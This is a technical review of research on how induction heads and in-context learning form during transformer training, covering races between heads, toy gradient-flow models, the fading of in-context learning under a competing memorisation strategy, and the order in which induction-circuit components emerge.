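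### One head at a time, then two

The deletions show which heads a finished network can spare, but not whether those heads mattered during training. Singh and colleagues therefore trained the network eight more times from the same starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head active. Every head learned the task almost perfectly on its own, but later than the full network did. The extra heads make learning faster even though the task doesn't require them.

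Head 3 learned fastest alone and also emerged first in the full network. Head 1 was the third slowest of the eight heads alone, but it emerged second when they all trained together. Changing the order of the training data made little or no difference to the findings, so chance in the data order is unlikely to explain this mismatch.

The researchers then trained Head 3 with one partner at a time. The loss curves moved close to that of the full network, so adding a single partner closes most of the speed gap between a lone head and the full network. But the pairs did not go through their phase changes in the order in which the partners emerge in the full network, as they would have if the partners' interactions with Head 3 explained that order. Singh and colleagues suggest that interactions among three or more heads may be responsible.

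Part of the mismatch could come from the measurements. The solo order is based on loss, which falls only when a head both finds the right label and copies it. The order in the full network is based on attention, which can be correct before the head copies anything useful. The paired runs are also judged by loss, which Head 3 can lower almost without help, so the loss curves may show little about when its partner formed. Tracking the partner's attention would test this more directly. However, Head 1 is also the second most accurate head when it works alone in the finished network, so its high rank there does not depend only on the attention measure.

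The researchers defined a head's learning time as the number of sequences it needed, training alone, to bring the loss below 40 per cent of its plateau value. Across 40 heads from five initializations, heads with shorter learning times tended to become stronger in the full network, though the correlation was only moderate. It was weaker than the correlation between a head's strength and its accuracy or loss when the researchers deleted the other heads after training. That is to be expected, since strength and accuracy describe the same finished head, while learning time comes from a separate training run.

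### The neural race

Singh and colleagues suggest that Head 3 may become the strongest because it is the quickest, as if the heads were racing to reduce the loss. The idea comes from earlier work by one of them. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied deep linear networks with added switches, or gates, that turn whole pathways on or off for different inputs. As in ordinary deep linear networks, each component of the task follows its own equation if the starting weights are suitably aligned. Within one component, the strength $B_e$ of a connection $e$ obeys

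$$\tau\frac{dB_e}{dt} = \sum_{p\,\ni\, e} B_{p\setminus e}\left[S_p - \sum_j B_j D_{jp}\right]$$

The outer sum runs over every pathway $p$ that uses the connection, $B_{p\setminus e}$ is the combined strength of the rest of that pathway, and $\tau$ sets the time scale. Inside the brackets, $S_p$ measures how strongly the pathway's input predicts the desired output. The second sum subtracts what all the pathways $j$ to the same output already contribute, where $D_{jp}$ measures how much their inputs overlap with those of $p$. Once a fast pathway brings the bracket close to zero, slower pathways that serve the same inputs learn little.

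Because of the outer sum, every pathway that uses a connection contributes to its updates, so connections shared by many pathways learn faster. Saxe and colleagues give the example of a network that must translate from any of several input domains to any of several output domains. With ten of each, there are 100 routes. If all the routes share one hidden layer, that layer's rate constant is 100 times as large as when each route has its own hidden layer, and the input and output layers' constant is ten times as large. In a network that contains both arrangements, the shared one therefore tends to learn the task first. This depends on small starting weights. With large ones, the loss decays smoothly from the start and the shared representation does not form.

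### Why the simplest race keeps the order

A race alone would not put Head 1 second. Suppose that each head is a product of two numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, that the products add up, and that their sum should reach 1. With a squared error and equal learning speeds, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = E\,v_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = E\,u_i, \qquad E = 1 - \sum_j u_j v_j$$

Other heads affect head $i$ only through the error $E$, which is the same for all of them. Let $s$ be the error accumulated so far, $s = \int E\,dt$. Adding the first two equations shows that $u_i + v_i$ grows in proportion to $e^s$, while the difference between the two numbers shrinks. Soon, therefore,

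$$u_i v_i \approx \tfrac14\left(u_i(0)+v_i(0)\right)^2 e^{2s}$$

In joint training, every head has the same $s$ at any moment, so heads cross any given threshold in order of their starting sums, largest first. A head that trains alone follows the same formula with its own error, so the order is the same. However, slow heads may never cross the threshold in joint training because the other heads eliminate the error first. Unequal learning speeds could also change the order of heads with nearly equal starting sums.

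The table follows three such heads until their products reach 0.1. In the last column, A and C share a first factor, as two induction heads would if they read from the same previous-token head.

| Head | Starting factors | Time alone | Time together, nothing shared | Time together, A and C share a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 and 0.03 | 2.81 | 2.86 | 2.18 |
| B | 0.015 and 0.015 | 3.10 | 3.24 | Never |
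| C | 0.01 and 0.01 | 3.51 | 4.10 | 2.21 |

When the heads share nothing, the example reproduces much of what happened in the transformer. Each head can learn the task alone, and the three together learn it faster than the fastest single head, with their combined output reaching 0.1 at 2.52 units of time. But unlike in the transformer, the heads emerge in the same order together as they do alone.

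The order changes when A and C share a factor. Both now contribute to its growth, so it grows faster and speeds them both up. C moves from last to second, almost level with A, and B stalls at about 0.05 because A and C have removed nearly all the error. This is a minimal example of the effect that Saxe and colleagues describe for connections on many pathways.

In the transformer, second-layer heads share inputs. Singh and colleagues tested which heads work together in the trained network by leaving one head active in each layer and checking which pairs did better than choosing at random between the two labels. Of the three previous-token heads in the first layer, one worked with Head 3 only, one with Heads 1 and 3, and one with Heads 1, 2 and 3. Head 1 therefore shares two previous-token heads with Head 3, more than any other head does. In the full network, Head 1 may benefit from previous-token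 heads that Head 3 has helped to train. When Head 1 is alone, only its own weak signal trains them, which takes longer.

This explanation is a guess, because we can't tell from a finished network's wiring which connection formed first. The transformer also trains with Adam, which evens out differences in gradient size, so extra gradient on a shared head should matter less than it does in the equation. The researchers could test the explanation by clamping the first layer's part so that it is already formed, then training each induction head alone. If the explanation is right, Head 1 should lose most of its delay relative to the others. They ran that clamp only with Head 3.

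### Do later heads fit what earlier heads leave over?

Division of labour could also change the order. Singh and colleagues' "residual heads" hypothesis is that later induction heads form to reduce the loss that earlier ones leave. The order would then depend partly on how well each later head makes up for Head 3's weaknesses, which can't be measured by training that head alone. The heads in the three-head example can't divide the labour, because the error is a single number that every head reduces in the same way. The transformer makes errors on many sequences and labels, so one head could do well on those that another handles poorly.

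The researchers looked for this in the trained network. Working alone, Head 3 gets 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong. If another head had specialised in those sequences, it should do better on them than it does overall. The researchers then repeated the comparison after giving every head perfect attention on the correct label, so that only copying errors remained, and Head 3 got 58 sequences wrong.

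| Head | Accuracy on all sequences | On the 1,553 that Head 3 gets wrong | With perfect attention, all sequences | With perfect attention, on the 58 that Head 3 gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | 24.1% | 50.0% | 24.1% |
| 1 | 76.5% | 64.8% | 82.8% | 86.2% |
| 2 | 75.1% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 20.7% |
| 4 | 42.9% | 33.0% | 62.1% | 22.4% |
| 5 | 64.7% | 56.4% | 65.4% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 16.6% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
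| 7 | 58.9% | 46.1% | 70.7% | 44.8% |

Without the help, all seven heads do worse on the sequences Head 3 gets wrong than they do overall. Singh and colleagues count this against the hypothesis and think those sequences are probably harder. But a head could concentrate on those sequences and still score below its own average on them if they were hard enough. A fairer test would compare each head's performance on them with its performance on equally difficult sequences that Head 3 gets right.

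The copying results are more favourable. Head 3's copying errors are relatively frequent when the correct label is 1 or 3, and Heads 1 and 5, which both emerge after it, make almost no errors on those labels. Head 1 gets 50 of the 58 sequences right, only slightly more than the 48 its overall rate would give. Head 5 gets only 29 right, below its average.

Copying also accounts for very few of Head 3's errors in the finished network. Perfect attention removes about 96 per cent of them, so a division of labour by label could help with only the remaining 4 per cent or so. Copying's share may have been larger while Head 1 was forming, which is when any leftover loss would have shaped it, but the researchers examined Head 3's errors only at the end of training. Repeating the analysis on checkpoints from the phase change would test the hypothesis more directly.

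Singh and colleagues also counted the paired runs against the hypothesis, because Head 3 and a partner did not reproduce the order. They concluded that they could not argue convincingly for or against it. The result on the 58 sequences was favourable but concerned only Head 1, and the hypothesis has to explain the other heads too. The team left the hypothesis out of the main paper and put the mixed results in an appendix for others to follow up.

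### Later work on how heads divide a task

The closest later studies use other tasks, and in some of them heads clearly fit what the model has not yet learned. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, trained attention layers without the softmax function to infer a linear rule from examples in the input. In one version, each head merges its query and key weights into a single matrix. The heads are then parallel two-factor products with a common error, much like those in the three-head example, and the loss falls in one abrupt drop. In the other version, the query and key weights are separate, each head can represent only one direction, and the loss falls in a series of drops. At each drop, a single head grows to fit the largest component of the data that the model has not yet learned, while the others hardly change.

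The time a head needs to learn a component is inversely proportional to the square of the component's size. In an experiment with components of size 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the smallest should take 16 times as long as the largest. Zhang and colleagues saw the same contrast between one drop in the loss and several when they put the softmax back.

The two versions differ in how much of the task one head can learn. A head with merged weights can learn all of it, leaving nothing for the others to fit, while a head that represents only one direction always leaves part of it unlearned. The induction heads resemble the merged version in this respect, because each can learn the image-and-label task by itself. That may be why they show such faint signs of specialisation.

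Even heads that end up attending to different positions may start by attending to the same ones. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers to predict tokens that depend on three groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. At first, all three heads attended to the most important group. One head then moved to the second group, and later another moved to the third. While a head was moving, it still attended partly to its old positions and added unwanted signals from them. In a simplified version of the model, the remaining heads learned to cancel those signals. When all the heads started with exactly equal attention weights, they never diverged and learned to attend only to the most important group.

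This supports a modified residual hypothesis. Heads that specialise later do respond to what remains unlearned, but they stop performing an earlier function to do so. This could also explain the redundancy among induction heads, if the first function nearly solves the task and little error remains to make any head switch. Yüksel and colleagues warn that researchers would miss this behaviour if they froze blocks of weights to train in stages, or analysed each head's training separately. Training a head alone would also hide it, because the head would have no others to duplicate or cancel.

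Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, found a similar sequence in a model simple enough to solve. The heads must pick out one informative token among tokens of pure noise. They quickly align with the part of the signal that is the same in every sequence, and only later diverge to learn the parts that vary. In a simulation with two heads and 10,000-dimensional tokens, learning the common part took about one unit of time, and specialisation began after about ten units. The exact time varied between runs because it depended on the random starting weights. Redundant heads also reduce accuracy in this model, because it averages all the heads' outputs equally and the poorly specialised ones keep adding noise that the others cannot fully remove.

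In one experiment, an attention head needed joint training to learn its task fully. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) compares ordinary joint training with training in phases, on a task where a four-head model must attend to two target symbols. Under joint training, two heads reached nearly the ideal preference for the targets over other symbols. Under a three-phase schedule, the first head did equally well, but the second head's preference averaged only about 0.4 and varied widely between runs.

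There is some evidence that induction heads in models trained on text specialise in different cases. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines two apparently redundant induction heads in the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small, using a method that breaks a layer's output into more interpretable features. One head specialises in cases where at least two preceding tokens match, such as predicting C after "A B" when "A B C" appeared earlier, and the other mostly handles shorter matches. This evidence comes from inspecting the ten features most associated with each head in a fully trained model, so it does not show which head formed first.

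Interactions between heads may also become more complicated in larger models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compares shifts in the induction scores of all heads in two Pythia language models. In the model with 14 million parameters, most heads' scores shifted in the same direction, by at most about 0.1. In the model with 160 million parameters, some heads' scores fell considerably while others rose. A single error signal that pushed all heads the same way, as in the three-head example, could produce the shifts in the smaller model but not those in the larger one.

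## In-context learning that needs a rival strategy to appear

The eight induction heads in the previous experiments all solved the task the same way. When the training data also allow a second way, the results of isolated and joint training can differ much more. In one small transformer, in-context learning appears quickly alongside a rival strategy that later replaces it, but stalls when it is the only strategy that works. Someone who studied in-context learning alone would not have predicted that it appears early or that it later disappears.

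### Fading while the loss falls

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image for the model to label. Three of the eight labelled images always showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could find a match and copy its label, which is in-context learning. Each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise every character's label, which is in-weights learning. Earlier work had found that in-context learning is encouraged by "bursty" data like these, in which items recur within a sequence much as a rare word tends to recur within one document.

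The researchers measured in-context learning on test sequences with randomly assigned labels of 0 and 1, so that memorised labels were useless. Accuracy on these sequences rose well above chance and then slowly declined, while the training loss kept falling. Stephanie Chan and others had used the same settings in 2022 but didn't see the decline, because they stopped after 500,000 updates, before the peak. The new runs lasted up to 50 million updates. The decline is odd because copying a label from the sequence is enough to solve every training example.

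Deeper models showed no consistent advantage. With more characters, in-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly, probably because each character came up less often and was harder to memorise. Making some characters moderately more common than others delayed both the rise and the fall of in-context learning, but a very uneven distribution prevented it. The researchers also replaced the images with clusters of token embeddings from the LLaMA language models. In-context learning was harder to get with these embeddings, but it still faded whenever it appeared.

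The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. At moderate strengths it kept in-context learning going for as long as the researchers trained, although in-weights learning faded instead. Penalising only the MLPs also helped, but penalising only the attention layers did not. Since other studies suggest that MLPs store much of what a model memorises, Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that the two strategies compete. They guessed that memorising wins because an attention head always gives some weight to the wrong positions, which keeps copying slightly imprecise. They still had no explanation for why in-context learning appears at all.

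### The strategy that wins

Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2025 in a network small enough to analyze, with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Flipping and rotating the characters gave them 12,800 classes, each with 20 images and a fixed label. Each training sequence has two image-label pairs and a query. One of the pairs always shows the query's class, usually in a different drawing.

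Four tests distinguished the possible strategies. In the examples below, the training data always pair X with 24, Y with 25, A with 7 and B with 9, and the last X is the query.

| Data | Example | Answer by copying from the sequence | Answer by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24 Y 25 X | 24 | 24 |
| In-context test | X 0 Y 1 X | 0 | 24, which is not in the sequence |
| In-weights test | A 7 B 9 X | None, as X has no match | 24, which is not in the sequence |
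| Context-constrained test | A 24 B 9 X | None, as X has no match | 24 |
| Flip test | X 25 Y 24 X | 25 | 24 |

The final network almost always fails the in-weights test, although the researchers had expected memorisation to win. Even after a run 16 times as long as the main one, it gave the right label only 0.08 per cent of the time. In the context-constrained test, it chose correctly between the two labels in the sequence 98.7 per cent of the time. The network has memorised that X goes with 24, but it can use this association only if 24 appears somewhere in the sequence, even if it appears next to the wrong character. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

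In-context learning and the hybrid coexist from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. The flip test shows which one dominates, because the two strategies give opposite answers on it. At first the network mostly follows the labels in the sequence, then the two are about equally strong, and finally the network follows the labels it has memorised.

The hybrid doesn't need an induction circuit. It uses patterns of the form "A appeared earlier and the current token is B, so predict C", where C is the same as A. For example, if 24 appeared earlier and the current token is X, it predicts 24. A network with a single attention layer learned the hybrid just as well. The two-layer network nevertheless uses both layers. Its accuracy on the context-constrained test fell to 57.5 per cent when the researchers removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, and to 59.3 per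 cent when they removed its contribution to the values.

### One second layer for both strategies

This detour occurs because the hybrid reuses the second layer of the induction circuit. While in-context learning dominates, first-layer heads attend from each label to the image before it, as previous-token heads do. During the transition, they switch to attending from each label to itself. The second layer still finds the label that fits the query and copies it, much as before.

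Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer learns to turn each label into a typical representation of its character. If so, the second layer always compares the query with a character, which is either the drawing that came before the label (in-context learning) or a memorised prototype (the hybrid). The researchers could not check the prototypes directly, but swapping weights between checkpoints supports the claim that the second layer makes the same kind of comparison under both strategies. When they gave every checkpoint the second layer and output weights from the end of training, the network behaved as before at every stage after the initial plateau. When they instead fixed the embeddings and first layer at one checkpoint, the network behaved much as it had at that checkpoint.

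This complicates the use of progress measures. In the flip test, the second-layer heads first attend to the label that in-context learning would choose and later to the other one. An induction score based on attention would therefore fall as if the induction heads were disappearing, even though the second layer still works the same way and only its input has changed.

The heads also work together differently from those in the earlier network, whose contributions added up. Here, sharpening the attention of any one second-layer head improved that head's accuracy when it worked alone, but often made the whole network worse. This is probably because eight heads have to store associations for 12,800 classes, so each association is spread over several heads. The researchers consider their evidence for this preliminary.

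### In-context learning alone and with its rival

In the central experiment, Singh and colleagues isolated in-context learning by changing the data rather than clamping part of the network. They shuffled the labels between sequences, as in their earlier image-and-label task, so that only in-context learning worked. The network stalled at a loss of about $\log 2$, the same plateau as in the earlier task, even though nothing competed with in-context learning. The same architecture had developed in-context learning quickly on the bursty data, where the hybrid also works.

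If the hybrid helps by training the shared second layer, supplying that layer already trained should end the stall. The researchers took the second layer and output weights from the end of the ordinary run, held them fixed, and trained the rest of the network on the shuffled data. The network learned to use context quickly. But the ordinary run had gone through a period of in-context learning, which might have changed those weights in ways that helped.

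They therefore repeated the test with a donor network trained only on sequences like A 24 B 9 X, which the hybrid can solve but in-context learning can't, so its training never rewarded in-context learning. The donor's second layer ended the new network's stall only if they took it from a checkpoint between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training. Singh and colleagues suggest that by the later checkpoints the layer has become too specialised to the hybrid.

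So the second layer can become reusable without any in-context learning. But the timing suggests that in the ordinary run both strategies train the shared layer together from early on, rather than the hybrid building it first and in-context learning using it later. In-context learning is already present in that run at about 3 million sequences, well before the hybrid-only run produces a second layer that can support it. The timings are not strictly comparable because the two runs use different data, and a half-formed layer may help more when it can keep training than when it is clamped.

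How well a transplanted layer works may also depend on routing, as it did in the earlier network. Repeating the rescue with donors from several seeds would show how much of the effect depends on matching initial weights.

The hybrid does not need in-context learning in return. When the researchers stopped the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, which made in-context learning impossible, the hybrid developed at nearly its usual pace. A finished hybrid can also keep in-context learning from forming. When the researchers continued training checkpoints from the hybrid-only run on the ordinary bursty data, the early checkpoints temporarily developed in-context learning, but the later ones never did. In-context learning thus benefits from the hybrid only while the hybrid is partly formed. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term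 from game theory.

They also tested whether in-context learning appears only because some heads happen to start close to it. They found the three first-layer heads that served as the network's previous-token heads, then retrained the network from the same initial weights with those heads switched off. In-context learning still appeared, but slightly later, and it faded more slowly.

The architecture matters more. In two-layer networks, in-context learning appeared on this task only with learned position embeddings, not fixed or rotary ones, although larger networks don't have this restriction. It also did not appear when the researchers reduced the data to 1,600 classes with five images each. When they added MLPs and used 12,800 classes with five images each, in-context learning faded and then returned, so it is hard to say what such a network's final strategy is.

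### Four vectors, two of them shared

Singh and colleagues summarised these interactions by extending their three-factor equation. The model now learns four vectors, $\mathbf a$, $\mathbf b$, $\mathbf c$ and $\mathbf d$, with targets marked by asterisks. Each strategy has a loss of its own:

$$L_1 = \sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2, \qquad L_2 = \sum_{i,j,k}\left(d^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - d_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

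The array of all products $a_i b_j c_k$ is called a tensor product, and each loss measures how far the model's array is from its target. $L_1$, which is the loss from the three-factor equation apart from a factor of one half, stands for in-context learning, and $L_2$ stands for the hybrid. Both contain $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$, which represent the shared second layer, while $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf d$ represent the two things that the first layer can do. The total loss is

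$$L = (L_1 + \mu_1)\,L_2 + \alpha\,|\mathbf a|^2|\mathbf d|^2$$

The two losses are multiplied because either strategy can solve the task. If $\mu_1$ is zero, the first term vanishes as soon as either strategy is perfect. If $\mu_1$ is positive, perfect in-context learning still leaves a loss of $\mu_1 L_2$, which only the hybrid can remove, so the hybrid has an advantage in the long run. The last term represents competition for the first layer, since it disappears only if $\mathbf a$ or $\mathbf d$ is zero. When $\alpha$ and $\mu_1$ are both positive, the loss reaches zero with $\mathbf a = \mathbf 0$ and the other three vectors at their targets.

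Gradient flow shows how one strategy can rise first and then give way:

$$\frac{d\mathbf a}{dt} = -L_2\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial\mathbf a} - 2\alpha|\mathbf d|^2\,\mathbf a, \qquad \frac{d\mathbf d}{dt} = -(L_1+\mu_1)\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial\mathbf d} - 2\alpha|\mathbf a|^2\,\mathbf d$$

Suppose $L_1$ starts at 1 and $\mu_1$ is 0.1. As in-context learning improves, the factor in front of the hybrid's gradient falls from 1.1 to 0.1. The hybrid then learns much more slowly but does not stop. Once the hybrid has brought $L_2$ close to zero, the first term in the equation for $\mathbf a$ contributes almost nothing, and the competition term shrinks $\mathbf a$ towards zero.

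The researchers set both $\mu_1$ and $\alpha$ to 0.1 in their simulations. They gave $\mathbf a$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ 20 entries each and $\mathbf d$ 160 entries, which makes the hybrid slower to learn. In most of 12 random starts, the in-context loss dropped sharply and later rose again as the hybrid took over. In some, the vectors never left the initial plateau.

These settings nearly guarantee the result, so a detail the researchers had not planned is more interesting. At about 5,000 iterations, when in-context learning was almost complete, the hybrid briefly got worse before recovering. The researchers then looked again at the transformer's loss on the context-constrained test and found a similar setback. They suspect competition, which fits the equation for $\mathbf d$ because, as $\mathbf a$ grows, the term that shrinks $\mathbf d$ gets stronger while the hybrid's own gradient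 gets weaker.

The equation explains well why transplanted weights rescue in-context learning. With $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ at their targets, only one factor is left to learn, and a single factor has no plateau. The equation explains less well why in-context learning stalls on the shuffled data, the contrast that prompted it. Neither set of the study's simulations removes the hybrid to see how long in-context learning takes alone, but the version with single numbers gives a rough idea. When all the numbers start at 0.01, adding a fourth that shares two of the others shortens the wait only from about 100 units of time to about 60, and a slower rival would help less. The hybrid seems to make more difference than that in the transformer, perhaps because its own part of the first layer is easier to learn than the equation assumes.

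### A change to the data that makes it last

When Singh and colleagues set $\mu_1$ to zero and changed nothing else, in-context learning still formed first, but it then persisted and $\mathbf d$ shrank to zero. This suggested that in-context learning should last in transformers if it forms faster than its rival and is no worse in the long run. It already formed faster on the bursty data, so they looked for a way to remove its long-run disadvantage.

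The hybrid strategy compares the query with a label that never changes, while in-context learning has to match the query to whichever of the 20 drawings of that character is in the sequence. To make this matching easier, the researchers used the same image for the query and its match in the sequence. Each class still had 20 images, so memorising their labels was as hard as before.

In-context learning now persisted in the two-layer network, and accuracy on the flip test approached 100 per cent. The researchers then trained 12-layer transformers with MLPs on the longer sequences from the 2023 study and made all three matching images identical to the query. In-context learning did not fade in these models either.

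This is a better test of the equation than the simulated rise and fall, because the prediction could easily have failed. But the equation has no term for images, so the researchers had to make the step from $\mu_1$ to identical drawings themselves. Identical drawings also make in-context learning easier to acquire, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this larger head start on persistence from the effect of equal final performance. In the 12-layer comparison, in-context learning had not completely faded by the end of training even in the baseline, so it could still be declining very slowly with identical drawings.

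Neither network was trained on natural text. In text, a repeated token has the same embedding each time, so it is more like the identical drawings than the varied ones. Literal copying might therefore last longer in a language model than the standard image task suggests. Matching words that are only similar in meaning would be more like matching different drawings.

Another way to make in-context learning last is to give the model too much to memorise. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ fixed Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. The model can estimate a chain's transition probabilities from the sequence with an induction circuit, or it can recognise which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence and recall memorised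 probabilities. With few chains, the induction circuit never took over. With an intermediate number, it formed and later gave way to memorisation, after an interval that grew roughly as

$$\Delta\tau_K \sim (K_2^* - K)^{-2}$$

As $K$ approaches the threshold $K_2^*$, the interval quadruples each time the remaining distance halves. Above the threshold, Gibson and colleagues expect in-context learning to last indefinitely, because the network can no longer store the chains reliably. In an extreme case, the main experiments in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) use a new set of classes for every sequence, about 410 million in all, so there is nothing to memorise.

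The layer that two strategies share can differ between tasks. With the Markov chains, both strategies that use transitions between states need a first layer that attends to the previous state, but their second layers differ. The second layer picks out the states that followed earlier copies of the current one when the network generalises, and attends broadly over the sequence when it memorises. In the image task, the strategies shared the second layer and differed in the first.

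A more radical view is that no second strategy has to help. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains fading as underfitting: a model learning to memorise its training tasks first learns a simplified version of the memorising solution, which happens to be close to the general rule. This would explain, without any race between circuits, why in-context learning comes first. It fits the image task less well, at least if in-context learning has to be a necessary stage on the way to memorisation, because the hybrid developed almost normally when the researchers blocked in-context learning.

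### Fading in models trained on text

Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the large, uneven vocabulary of natural language might delay the loss of in-context learning in language models past the point where training usually ends. Later studies have found related losses in language models, but these are narrower than a general loss of in-context learning.

The most direct evidence comes from *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024), which tested checkpoints of the language model Pythia-1.4B on syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are". When X was a token the model had never seen, accuracy rose early in training and later fell below chance. With ordinary letters, accuracy kept improving until it was nearly perfect. The paper found a similar rise and fall in MultiBERTs, which learn to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next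 one. The test there was whether a probe could tell nouns from adjectives by position alone when random vectors replaced both words.

The circuit itself may still be intact. In a small model trained on an artificial version of the noun-and-adjective task, Anand and colleagues found that trained embeddings move far away from their random starting vectors. An unseen token's vector is then unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so a working circuit could fail because it can't process the input. Their experiment with GPT-2 Large also suggests this. They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps while replacing about a tenth of the tokens with random vectors. Accuracy on syllogisms with unseen tokens rose from 2 to 92.7 per cent, while accuracy with ordinary letters hardly changed. The model could already do the reasoning, and it probably learned to apply it to unfamiliar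 vectors.

L2 regularization, the remedy from 2023, did not prevent this kind of fading in their small model. Repeatedly resetting the embeddings early in training did prevent it, and the model could still memorise common tokens afterwards.

Skills stored in the weights, rather than learned in context, can fade too. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it continued "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". Accuracy on names like Sue reached 94 per cent after 925 updates but was close to zero by update 3,500, because the model's general preference for "he" had overtaken the rule linking the name to the pronoun. The same rise and fall occurred in the smallest Pythia models, but not in those with 410 million parameters or more. Adding many more supporting examples after the collapse did not restore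 the rule, just as bursty data did not produce in-context learning in the image task once the hybrid was complete.

In a larger language model, one way of using the context can replace another without any overall loss. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in *From Copying to Composition*. Their prompts define endings for invented words, such as one for "big" and one for "many", and the model must then produce a combination that none of the examples show. Early in training, the ending in the most similar example influences the answer most, which favours copying it. Between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens, the requested property becomes more influential than that ending. Accuracy exceeds chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model reliably writes the missing form by itself at about 3.6 trillion.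 Here a more demanding use of the context replaces copying, whereas in the image task memorised labels replaced it.

Training on this task alone changes the order in which influence shifts and accuracy rises. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model on it, the two changes happened together, but with more closely spaced checkpoints, accuracy rose first. In the ordinary training of OLMo-2-7B, the two changes are more than 800 billion tokens apart.

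## Which part of the induction circuit forms first

The three-factor equation doesn't determine which part of an induction circuit forms first, because its factors are interchangeable. In a slightly richer toy model, copying to the output forms first, then the induction head's matching, and then attention to the previous item. The parts seem to form in the opposite order in a small language model trained on text, with previous-token heads appearing before induction heads. Much of this conflict comes from how the researchers measured when each part formed.

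### A transformer reduced to three numbers

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) first trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs on lists of item-label pairs. The trained weights had such a simple structure that the researchers could design a minimal version of the model around it.

In the minimal task, each sequence has $N$ item-label pairs, followed by one of the items again, and the model must output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors of length $D$, so there is nothing to memorise. Each item also carries a random position tag $\mathbf p_i$. Its label carries the same tag with the two halves swapped, $M\mathbf p_i$, which lets a head learn to find the item that belongs to a label. The repeated item at the end has no tag. The loss is the squared error of the prediction at this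 last token.

Each attention layer has one matrix instead of separate query and key matrices, and no value or output matrix. A layer appends its output to the vector at each position rather than adding it, so outputs from different layers never overlap. After the attention layers, a linear layer produces the answer. Keeping the outputs separate removes most of the routing problem that made transplanted layers unreliable in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

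The model has $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 when $D$ is 32. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can move them in only 19 independent directions, whatever the values of $D$ and $N$. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, to approximate a small random start, and that every update uses the gradient of the population loss (the average loss over the whole data distribution) instead of a batch. It also assumes isotropic data, meaning that rotating all the items and labels together, or all the position tags, leaves their distribution unchanged.

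This symmetry limits the weights to a few directions of change. Let $G$ be the average gradient for a block of weights that compares items with items. Rotating the items and labels by a matrix $E$ turns $G$ into $E^\top G E$, but it doesn't change the data distribution, so it can't change $G$. Therefore $G = E^\top G E$ for every $E$, which is possible only if $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. All $D^2$ weights in the block then move along a single direction. Blocks that compare position tags have two directions, the identity and the swap $M$, and blocks that mix items with tags receive no gradient. Zero weights fit this pattern, and each update preserves it. In total, there are 3 directions in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer.

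When the researchers trained the model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, three of the 19 coefficients grew much larger than the rest. Together they form an induction circuit:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item.
- $\gamma$ copies the label that the second layer finds to the output.

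The researchers then trained only these three, which make up the whole circuit, and it formed in nearly the same way, though slightly faster. In the image task, in-context learning stalled without the strategy that competed with it. Here the vectors are random and new each time, so no competing strategy can form to help or hinder in-context learning.

### Why copying comes first

To prove that the parameters emerge in a fixed order, Muşat and colleagues train only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using gradient flow from zero. They assume that all input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and that the final item always repeats the last item in the list. The model can't use this fixed position, because the random tags carry no information about absolute position. They define a parameter as having emerged when it first reaches one half. With enough pairs, $\gamma$ always emerges first,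 $\beta$ second and $\alpha$ last.

The reason lies in what untrained attention does. Let $w$ be the attention that the last label pays to its own item, and $v$ the attention that the final item pays to that label:

$$w = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}, \qquad v = \frac{s}{s+2N-1}, \qquad s = e^{\beta w}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero, both layers spread their attention evenly. The second layer then returns the average of all the items and labels, which includes the correct label at a weight of $1/2N$. Outputting this average is slightly better than outputting nothing, so $\gamma$ immediately starts to grow at a rate of $1/N$. The model can therefore move away from zero, which the three-factor equation does not allow.

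With 16 pairs and even attention, the best value of $\gamma$ lowers the loss only from 1 to about 0.97, so someone watching the loss would see little more than a plateau while the copying weights form.

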